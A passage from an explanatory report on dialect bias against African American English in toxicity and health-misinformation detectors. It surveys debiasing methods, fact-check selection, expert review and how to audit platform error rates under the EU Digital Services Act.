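If existing labels are biased, developers can try to stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried this with adversarial training in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. In their system, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic. An adversary uses the same numbers to guess whether the tweet is in AAE.

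The encoder and classifier first learn to detect toxic tweets in the ordinary way. Xia and colleagues then train the adversary to recognise AAE, and retrain the encoder so that the adversary's guesses become no better than chance. In this phase, the encoder and classifier try to minimise:

0.05 × error in predicting toxicity + 0.95 × distance of the adversary's guess from 50:50

Xia and colleagues tried this on two datasets and measured the false positive rate (FPR) for the "offensive" or "abusive" label on AAE tweets. They also tested both classifiers on about 20,000 tweets from Blodgett's AAE collection, assuming that all of these tweets were harmless.

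| Training data | AAE tweets tested | FPR, ordinary training | FPR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 100,000 tweets | Blodgett's collection | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | Blodgett's collection | 23.7% | 24.3% |

Adversarial training helped a little with the larger dataset and not at all with the smaller one. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had labelled 97% of the African American English (AAE) tweets in the smaller test set as toxic. Only 49 were labelled non-toxic, so a rise of four percentage points in the false positive rate is about two tweets. But the rate also rose slightly on Blodgett's much larger collection, so the small test set can't be the whole explanation. If nearly every AAE tweet in the training data is labelled toxic, it is hard to stop the classifier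 from relying on dialect without also making it worse at detecting toxicity.

Overall accuracy fell by about one point on both datasets. Xia and colleagues give no false positive rate for other tweets, so the gap between dialects may not have narrowed even where the rate for AAE tweets fell. The method also hid the dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points, and further training sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. Hiding the dialect could even be harmful for health claims, because a detector needs to recognise AAE to interpret its negation correctly.

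### Filtering or correcting the data

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several ways of dealing with biased training data. One method removed the tweets that simple classifiers labeled correctly, on the theory that a particular word or spelling revealed the label. Another kept only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify. They also tried debiased training, which uses a crude model that predicts toxicity from dialect alone and encourages the main model to learn from everything else.

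They measured the FPR on AAE tweets, and then how often each classifier flagged 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their own race.

| Training method | FPR, AAE tweets | Flag rate, Black authors | Flag rate, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Easily predicted tweets removed | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% |
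| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Some AAE tweets relabelled | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Of the filters, keeping only the hardest third of the training data worked best for AAE tweets. But the resulting classifier flagged Black authors 1.84 times as often as white authors, up from 1.74 times with the original data. Filtering probably did so little because it removes some training tweets without changing the labels on the rest. If annotators marked many harmless AAE tweets as toxic, the classifier still learns the same mistake from those that remain.

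Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the labels by having GPT-3 translate tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic into white-aligned English. They then ran a toxicity classifier on the translations. If the classifier rated a translation harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and when three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% on average. The difference in flag rates between Black and white authors fell from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7.

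This result needs some caution, because the method could only change labels from toxic to harmless, and only for AAE tweets, so a classifier trained on the new labels would flag fewer of those tweets. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much real abuse in AAE the new classifier missed. They warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, since the model had probably seen little AAE, and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as annotators.

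Comparing a detector's verdicts on a post and its translation may work better for health claims than for tone. A translation can easily lose the friendliness of a greeting, but it should keep a factual claim intact. If the detector labels a post false and its translation accurate, at least one verdict is wrong or the translation has changed the claim, so a person should look at both. The translator would still have to translate negatives correctly.

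### Teaching the classifier about dialect

Developers can train a classifier to recognise dialect instead of hiding dialect from it. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, used about 45,000 online posts that people had labelled for five properties, such as whether a post was offensive, lewd or aimed at a social group. They hoped that a model also trained to identify AAE would stop mistaking the dialect's features for offensiveness. The table gives the FPR and then the false negative rate (FNR) for offensive posts, in per cent.

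| What the model learned | AAE posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 37.2 / 8.2 | 19.0 / 10.7 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4 / 6.2 | 19.3 / 10.9 |
| All five properties | 33.1 / 6.6 | 18.1 / 10.4 |
| All five properties and dialect | 35.3 / 6.5 | 18.9 / 10.4 |

Training the model to predict dialect as well as offensiveness slightly reduced both false positives and false negatives on posts in African American English (AAE). Adding dialect didn't help a model already trained to predict all five properties, and its false positive rate on AAE posts rose by about two percentage points. In every version, the model wrongly flagged AAE posts nearly twice as often as other posts.

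The true gap may be larger than the measured one. The posts had no dialect labels, so Spliethöver and colleagues used a classifier that found 74% of AAE tweets and mistook 19% of other tweets for AAE. If only 2% of the posts were in AAE, as in the Twitter data used to train the classifier, just 7% of those it labelled AAE would really be AAE. Random errors on that scale would hide most of the difference between the dialects.

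Xia and colleagues trained a model to ignore dialect, and Spliethöver and colleagues trained one to recognize it. Both methods changed the false positive rate by only a few points. Both also relied on labels from annotators who may have misjudged African American English, and neither corrects those labels.

### Steering a language model

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduces a method that doesn't require retraining the language model. Each layer of a model represents the input text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave each model 7,000 tweets in African American English, along with translations into Standard American English. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a "dialect direction".

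They then identified the most influential layers by scrambling the AAE words in a text, restoring the original activations one layer at a time, and recording how much each restoration increased the model's tendency to continue in AAE. The method adds the dialect direction to the activations of the top four layers while the model runs.

The researchers tested how six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Steering raised the share of tweets that got the same label in both dialects by 4 to 14 percentage points. The share rose from 74% to 86% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 65% for Llama-3.1-70B. Fine-tuning raised it by at most 5 points. Steering also made Standard American English text harder for the models to predict, by less than 5% for five models but by 19% for Phi-3. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by no more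 than 2.5 points.

More agreement does not necessarily mean fewer errors, because a model can give both versions of a tweet the same wrong label. Llama-3.1-70B often changed its label even between two African American English versions of the same tweet, which suggests that much of its inconsistency has nothing to do with dialect. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a misinformation detector. It also requires access to a model's activations, so fact-checkers who pay to use a closed model over the internet can't use it.

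### A different threshold for each dialect

A platform can also keep the same detector and change the score at which it flags a post. The scores below are invented to illustrate a detector that tends to score accurate AAE posts too high.

| Posts | Scores |
|---|---|
| SAE, accurate | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.72 |
| SAE, misinformation | 0.40, 0.62, 0.74, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.97 |
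| AAE, accurate | 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.71, 0.76, 0.83 |
| AAE, misinformation | 0.45, 0.66, 0.73, 0.79, 0.82, 0.86, 0.89, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 |

Counting the posts on each side of three possible thresholds gives these error rates:

| Threshold | SAE, FPR / FNR | AAE, FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 10% / 20% | 30% / 20% |
| 0.80 | 0% / 40% | 10% / 40% |
| 0.84 | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% |

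With a threshold of 0.70 for everyone, the detector wrongly flags accurate posts three times as often in AAE as in SAE. If the platform raises the threshold to 0.80 for AAE only, the detector wrongly flags 10% of accurate posts in both dialects. But it then misses 40% of the misinformation in AAE, twice the share it misses in SAE. The change treats AAE writers more fairly but exposes their readers, many of whom probably speak AAE too, to more misinformation.

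A single threshold of 0.84 would satisfy equalised odds, but it would miss half of the misinformation in each dialect. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a real test, in which a classifier was trained with a penalty for scoring the two dialects differently. On the paper's combined toxicity dataset, the FPRs with the penalty were nearly equal, at 36% for AAE and 34% for SAE, compared with 30% and 5% without it. The classifier trained with the penalty also missed more than 60% of the toxic tweets in each dialect. Results varied greatly between training runs, probably because some runs flagged almost everything and others almost nothing.

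Many people object to separate thresholds on principle. If two users post the same false claim and both posts score 0.75, the platform flags the SAE post and leaves the AAE post up, treating the two users differently because of how they write. One reply is that the same score is stronger evidence of misinformation in an SAE post than in an AAE post. In the invented data, two of the three SAE posts that score between 0.70 and 0.80 are misinformation, compared with two of the four AAE posts in that range. This difference justifies a higher threshold for AAE, but some readers still see more misinformation as a result.

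The practical objections are at least as serious. The platform would have to guess the dialect of every post, and people who spread hoaxes could imitate African American English (AAE) to avoid being flagged. The platform would also need many correctly labelled AAE posts to choose the threshold. One of Halevy and colleagues' test sets had only 17 harmless AAE tweets, so wrongly flagging one more would raise the false positive rate by about six percentage points.

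Halevy and colleagues' system sends a tweet to a second classifier, trained on African American English (AAE), if the general classifier flags it and a dialect model identifies it as AAE. On a hate speech dataset, this reduced the false positive rate for AAE from 3.5% to 0.8% but raised the false negative rate from 52% to 80%. Misidentified dialect also caused errors. Of 17 mistakes the researchers examined on tweets identified as AAE, three were toxic tweets that weren't in AAE. The general classifier had flagged two of these, both hostile to Black people, but the AAE classifier did not.

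### Choosing which claims to check

A fairer detector won't help a community much if fact-checkers never look at the rumours that circulate there. Neumann and Wolczynski simulated a majority, a minority and a small group of experts on Twitter, and varied three steps in choosing which claims to fact-check. They took the follower network from a dataset of about 450,000 users, which an algorithm had divided into communities by who followed whom. Each of the ten repetitions used a random 15% of the accounts in the three communities.

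Every simulated user had two belief scores, one for the majority's main topic and one for the minority's, each ranging from 0 (well informed) to 1 (badly misled). Both communities started equally uninformed, while the experts knew both topics well. Users mostly posted about topics that mattered to them, and misled users posted and shared more false claims. A few accounts were bots that spread misinformation. Reading a false claim raised a user's belief score, and reading a true one lowered it. The researchers adjusted the settings until false claims spread further than true ones, as an earlier study had found in real Twitter data.

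Halfway through, a model began choosing claims for fact-checkers. It learned from a sample of claims that simulated users had labelled as worth checking or not, and it used only the way claims spread, not their wording. Neumann and Wolczynski tried all 12 combinations of these options:

- The training claims were either the most shared overall or an equal number of the most shared from each community.
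- The people who labelled them came from the whole network at random, from each community in equal numbers, or from the community that knew most about the topic.
- Fact-checkers took either the model's top claims overall or an equal number of top claims on each topic.

The table shows how much belief scores improved compared with no fact-checking, with more weight given to the topics that mattered to each user. Each option's figures are averages over the other choices.

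| Step | Option | Majority | Minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training claims | Most shared overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
| | Most shared in each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labels | Random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| | Equal numbers from each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| | Most knowledgeable community | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
| Claims checked | Top claims overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
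| | Top claims on each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

More diverse training claims and labels helped everyone, but the majority most. Checking the top claims on each topic lowered the ratio from 1.94 to 1.32, but also reduced the average benefit across the network from 0.030 to 0.025.

The ratio alone can be misleading. Training on diverse claims and checking topic by topic each raised the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022. The first widened the ratio because the majority gained even more, while the second narrowed it partly because the majority's benefit fell. Someone who cares mainly about how well the minority is protected would value both changes equally. By that standard, the best change was to use labels from the most knowledgeable community instead of random users, which more than tripled the minority's benefit.

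The published rule for labelling seems to contradict that last result. Under this rule, a user marks a false claim as worth checking with a probability equal to the user's belief score. An expert with a score of 0.1 would mark only 10% of false claims and 90% of true ones, while a badly misled user with a score of 0.8 would mark 80% of the false ones. This would make experts the worst labellers. The formula may be a misprint, but the benefit of expert labels is uncertain until someone checks the code.

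Topic-by-topic checking also worked because the simulation had only two topics. Half of all checks went to the topic that mattered most to the minority, although the minority had no more than about a quarter of the accounts. If there were 20 topics and only one was of special interest to the minority, the same rule would give that topic a twentieth of the checks. Real fact-checkers would have to decide how many checks to reserve for each community. The simulation also sorted every claim into the right topic, which Neumann and Wolczynski acknowledge would be difficult in practice.

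The simulation also makes fact-checking look more effective than it is, because it assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes and that a claim they find false disappears completely. It therefore can't show the effects of false positives. Its communities were clusters of Twitter users who were probably interested in science, with no differences in language or access to a doctor. The general lesson still seems sound, because a claim that few people see will rarely top a list ranked partly by reach. A fact-checker who can handle 20 health claims a week might reserve four places for rumours in Spanish, but would then have to leave four claims with larger audiences unchecked.

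### Review by people who know the community

People who know a community's language and concerns can correct many of a detector's false positives. In the earlier example of 10,000 AAE posts, the detector flagged 920 posts, of which 350 were false and 570 were accurate. If AAE speakers with medical training reviewed every flag and were right 90% of the time, they would clear 513 of the accurate posts, reducing the FPR from 6% to 0.6%. They would also mistakenly clear 35 false posts, raising the FNR from 30% to 37%.

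At two minutes per post, this would take about 31 hours. Finding the 150 false posts that the detector missed would take about 303 hours, or two hours for each false post, because reviewers would have to read the other 9,080 posts. Reports from users and community groups could shorten the search, but the work would then fall on the people whom the detector already serves badly.

Qualified reviewers are also scarce, especially in regions with few fact-checkers per person. Tech Policy Press' *The fairness of the factchecking and its impact on social media* notes that platforms often lack partners who understand the local context when they try to counter election misinformation. Hiring people from the right country isn't enough, as one company found when it assigned Kenyan moderators to Swahili dialects they didn't know.

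Review also has to be fast. Neumann and Wolczynski cite evidence that most engagement with misinformation happens within about 30 hours. If the only qualified reviewer for a language works one day a week, a rumour may reach most of its audience before the reviewer sees it.

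## What would it take to audit a deployed detector?

To tell whether a remedy has narrowed a gap between groups, a platform needs each group's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) before and after the change. No platform appears to publish these rates for health misinformation by dialect. The statistical methods for measuring them are standard, but the labelling is expensive and outsiders usually lack the data. The test results and company figures below concern offensive language or all banned content, not health misinformation specifically.

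### Why public tests don't settle the question

Researchers test models they have trained themselves or can prompt, while platforms run private ones. X's *DSA transparency report* describes a mix of fixed rules and machine-learning models. Human reviewers check some flagged posts, and X acts on others automatically, depending on the model's past accuracy. If X measures that accuracy across all posts, a model could qualify for automatic action while performing poorly on posts in African American English (AAE).

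Even a test of the right model goes out of date when the company changes the threshold, because the error rates change with it.

Researchers who collect public posts a month later also miss posts the platform has removed, including accurate ones it removed by mistake. The platform still has the removed posts, but its reviewers mostly see posts that a detector or a user has flagged. Auditors can use labels on these reviewed posts to calculate the detector's precision but not its false negative rate, because most of the misinformation it missed is not among them.

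Appeals reveal many mistakes, but they don't fill the gap, because someone who struggles with the language of the appeal form may never file an appeal. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the European Union (EU) appealed through the platforms' own systems.

### Designing the audit

An auditor first identifies the harm to investigate, which determines the groups to compare and whether to measure the false positive rate or the false negative rate. If the auditor records these choices and the smallest gap worth finding before anyone sees the results, it is harder to pick a flattering comparison later.

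The platform then copies a random sample of health posts as users publish them, before the detector can remove any. It stores each post with its score, the threshold, the model's version and what happened next. The sample should include posts that a language filter or the check-worthiness step discarded, or the audit will cover only the last stage. Choosing posts by keyword would miss some health posts, such as those that call diabetes "sugar".

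Next, people who know the dialect or language restate what each post claims, and clinicians judge the claim against the evidence available when it was posted. Both groups should receive flagged and unflagged posts in mixed order, without knowing which ones the detector flagged. Labellers who know may defer to the detector, which would make wrongful flags look correct. Some posts will have no clear answer, so the auditor can calculate the rates twice, counting those posts first as accurate and then as false.

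Labelling mistakes matter most among unflagged posts. In the earlier example of 10,000 AAE posts, the detector did not flag 8,930 accurate posts and 150 false ones. If labellers wrongly called just 1% of those accurate posts false, the measured FNR would rise from 30% to about 40%. A second expert could check every unflagged post that the first labelled false, only about 240 posts.

Finally, the auditor reports the FPR and FNR for each group with a confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. If a detector flags six of 100 accurate posts, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 12%. Small test sets have led to overconfident claims about bias. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, considers a system that identifies whom a pronoun refers to and is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. Calling it biased with 95% confidence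 would require a dataset 3.8 times as large as the largest then available.

### How many posts must experts label?

Auditors conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of posts needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from 80% power. For false positive rates of 2% and 6%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0564) / 0.0016, or about 370 accurate posts per group.

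Finding those posts takes much more labelling. Suppose that 3% of a random sample is in AAE and 5% of posts are misinformation. Accurate AAE posts then make up only 2.85% of the sample, and false ones make up 0.15%.

| Gap to detect | Posts needed per group | Random posts to label |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, 2% and 6% | 370 accurate | 13,000 |
| FPR, 2% and 4% | 1,140 accurate | 40,000 |
| FNR, 20% and 30% | 290 false | 193,000 |
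| FNR, 20% and 25% | 1,090 false | 727,000 |

Labelling 193,000 posts at two minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. A random sample would contain so many posts in Standard American English (SAE) that the auditor would know their rate almost exactly, and so would need fewer AAE posts. The auditor would still have to label around 112,000 posts in total.

### Sampling where the errors are

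Stratified sampling reduces the number of posts an audit needs by dividing them into groups and sampling the important groups more heavily. If a dialect model sorts the posts first, the auditor can draw equal numbers in AAE and SAE. At 5% misinformation, 5,800 posts in each dialect should contain 290 false ones, so the total sample falls from 193,000 to 11,600. Dialect models make mistakes, so people who know AAE should confirm the dialect. The auditor also needs to include some posts that the model left out, or the audit will cover only the most recognisable AAE.

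The auditor can then sample flagged and unflagged posts at different rates, as long as the calculation corrects for the difference. In the example of 10,000 AAE posts, suppose experts label half of the 920 flagged posts and a fifth of the 9,080 unflagged ones. They should find about 175 false posts among the flagged and 30 among the unflagged. Each labeled post counts as two if it was flagged and five if it was not, which gives 350 false posts caught, 150 missed and an FNR of 30%. Without those weights, the FNR would appear to be 15%.

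Dividing posts only by whether the detector flagged them reduces the number to label from 5,800 to about 4,900, for the same precision in the AAE estimate. The reduction is small because the missed posts are still scattered among thousands of accurate ones. Dividing the posts by the detector's scores as well helps more. If 120 of the 150 missed posts were among the 1,000 unflagged posts with the highest scores, sampling heavily from those 1,000 would reduce the number to about 2,750. The auditor would still have to label some low-scoring posts, since those may include rumours that the detector doesn't recognise.

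### When there are no posts in the dialect

Developers who have no labelled posts in AAE can use *FuzzE* (Rios, 2020) as a stopgap. This tool rewrites labelled SAE tweets to resemble AAE and measures how a classifier's error rates change. It uses three rewriting methods. One translates the tweet into French and then into AAE-like English, another substitutes the most similar real AAE tweet, and the third borrows only that tweet's distinctive words. The tool then averages the three estimates of the change in error rates.

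Rios checked the estimates on two offensive-language datasets. For each one, Rios trained 100 versions of a simple classifier on different random samples of the data, then compared each version's gap on the rewritten tweets with its gap on real AAE tweets. In the two datasets, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.35 for gaps in the FPR, and 0.56 and 0.51 for gaps in the FNR. Even the highest correlation, 0.56, means the estimates account for only about 31% of the variation in the real gaps. The classifiers were all of one type, so the tool might do better or worse at comparing different types.

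*FuzzE*'s rewriting often removed the offensive words from tweets, so Rios added them back at the end. Without that step, *FuzzE* ranked classifiers by false positive rate (FPR) gap in roughly the reverse order on the dataset where Rios tried this. Rewriting a health claim could similarly remove the "not" from "vaccines do not cause autism". Nobody seems to have tried *FuzzE* on health misinformation. It could help a developer discard the worst of 20 candidate detectors before paying for labels, but Rios warns that people must label real data from minority groups if a system could harm those groups.

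Outsiders can also audit a system by sending it test messages. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, this way and found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects of English. They also found problems in an existing set of tweets that crowdworkers had translated from African American English (AAE) into Standard American English. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and in more than 10% of the pairs the AAE version contained more swear words. A detector that treated the two versions differently might be reacting to formality or swearing instead of dialect.

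A platform's detector gives no response to posts that it leaves up, so an outsider can't tell whether one of these posts scored low or never reached the detector. Testing the detector by posting false health claims would also expose real readers to them.

### What European law requires

The European Union adopted the *Digital Services Act* in 2022. Article 15 requires platforms, apart from most small firms, to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report these indicators separately for each official language of the member states.

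The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) turns this into a form with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is 100% minus the FNR. The form has no field for the FPR, but readers can work it out if all three figures come from the same representative sample. They first find the base rate:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision]

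Chouldechova's formula then gives the FPR. But the instructions make such a sample less likely, because they call for the three measures "for automatically removed content". Removed posts alone aren't enough to calculate recall, which also depends on the posts the system missed.

The form has no separate category for health misinformation. The closest categories are misinformation, under harm to civic discourse or elections, and "risk for public health", under public security. Companies must report each classifier separately, so a company that used a dedicated health misinformation detector would have to report that detector's figures.

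### What the 2026 reports disclose

The first reports in the new format appeared in early 2026 and cover July to December 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports from eight platforms. The figures cover all kinds of banned content.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
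| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | Unclear |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |

Facebook's automated moderation missed 48% of the content that broke its rules, according to the company's own figures. Its accuracy still rounds to 100%, presumably because rule-breaking content is a tiny share of all posts. LinkedIn's breakdown is unclear because Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that it covers 22 languages and in another that it is by country.

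Several of these figures can't describe ordinary posts. If TikTok's three figures come from one sample, the formula implies that about 96% of the posts in it broke the rules and that the system flagged roughly 60% of the harmless ones. TikTok may have tested its system mostly on posts that already looked suspicious. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one sample, because a system with 94% precision and 95% recall must be at least about 89% accurate. YouTube's recall of 0.15% suggests YouTube defined recall differently from the other platforms.

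Reliable figures matter more as platforms rely less on human reviewers. Drecksler writes in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026) that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. If precision was still 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automatic removals would have been mistakes.

Platforms also send the EU a public record of each moderation decision. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025, but the records don't include the posts, so nobody can label the posts. *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that the DSA doesn't require platforms to state the content's language either.

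### Languages the reports leave out

The breakdown covers the EU's 24 official languages. These don't include Arabic, Somali or Vietnamese, so a platform could miss most health misinformation in Somali and the form wouldn't show it. Dialects aren't reported separately, so a post in Nigerian English from Dublin counts as English. A Polish post from Dublin is counted with the much larger number from Poland. Reporting by country hides even more, since a figure for Ireland combines English, Irish, Polish and every other language used there. Snapchat says it reports by country because it generally doesn't track the language of posts.

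Other parts of the DSA could fill these gaps. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health and the right to non-discrimination, and to consider linguistic differences. But participants at a workshop held by Erdocia and Walsh said that risk assessments rarely separate results by language, and that no harm to a minority-language community had yet led to enforcement. Erdocia and Walsh want regulators to treat a persistent failure to moderate non-official languages as a systemic risk in itself.

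The platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, but they have a lot of influence over what the auditor checks. In its audit report, X (2025) lists "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" among its own responsibilities. An auditor could confirm that X met its benchmarks without comparing error rates between dialects.

Article 40 offers the best route to the audit described above. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and this data could include scores and samples of unflagged posts. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Trujillo and colleagues cite research describing substantial barriers to access, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists an investigation into researchers' access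 to TikTok's data as still under way. Participants in Erdocia and Walsh's workshop said that researchers have used their access overwhelmingly to study English.

### The position in the United States

No US federal law appears to require platforms to publish their detectors' error rates or to give researchers the data to measure them. Neumann and colleagues explain that the main federal law on the subject, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects platforms from lawsuits over users' posts unless the platform materially contributes to the harmful content. Someone who stopped taking insulin because of a post that a detector missed would therefore usually have no claim against the platform. Neumann and colleagues argue that this protection helped online services grow but gave them little reason to deal with harmful posts.

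European law does little for speakers of African American English (AAE), most of whom live in the United States. The reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act describe moderation in the EU, and the law gives researchers access to data for studying risks there, so a European audit of English-language posts would include very few in AAE. An American researcher could recruit clinicians and AAE speakers to label posts, but would still need the company's cooperation to get the detector's scores and the posts it removed.
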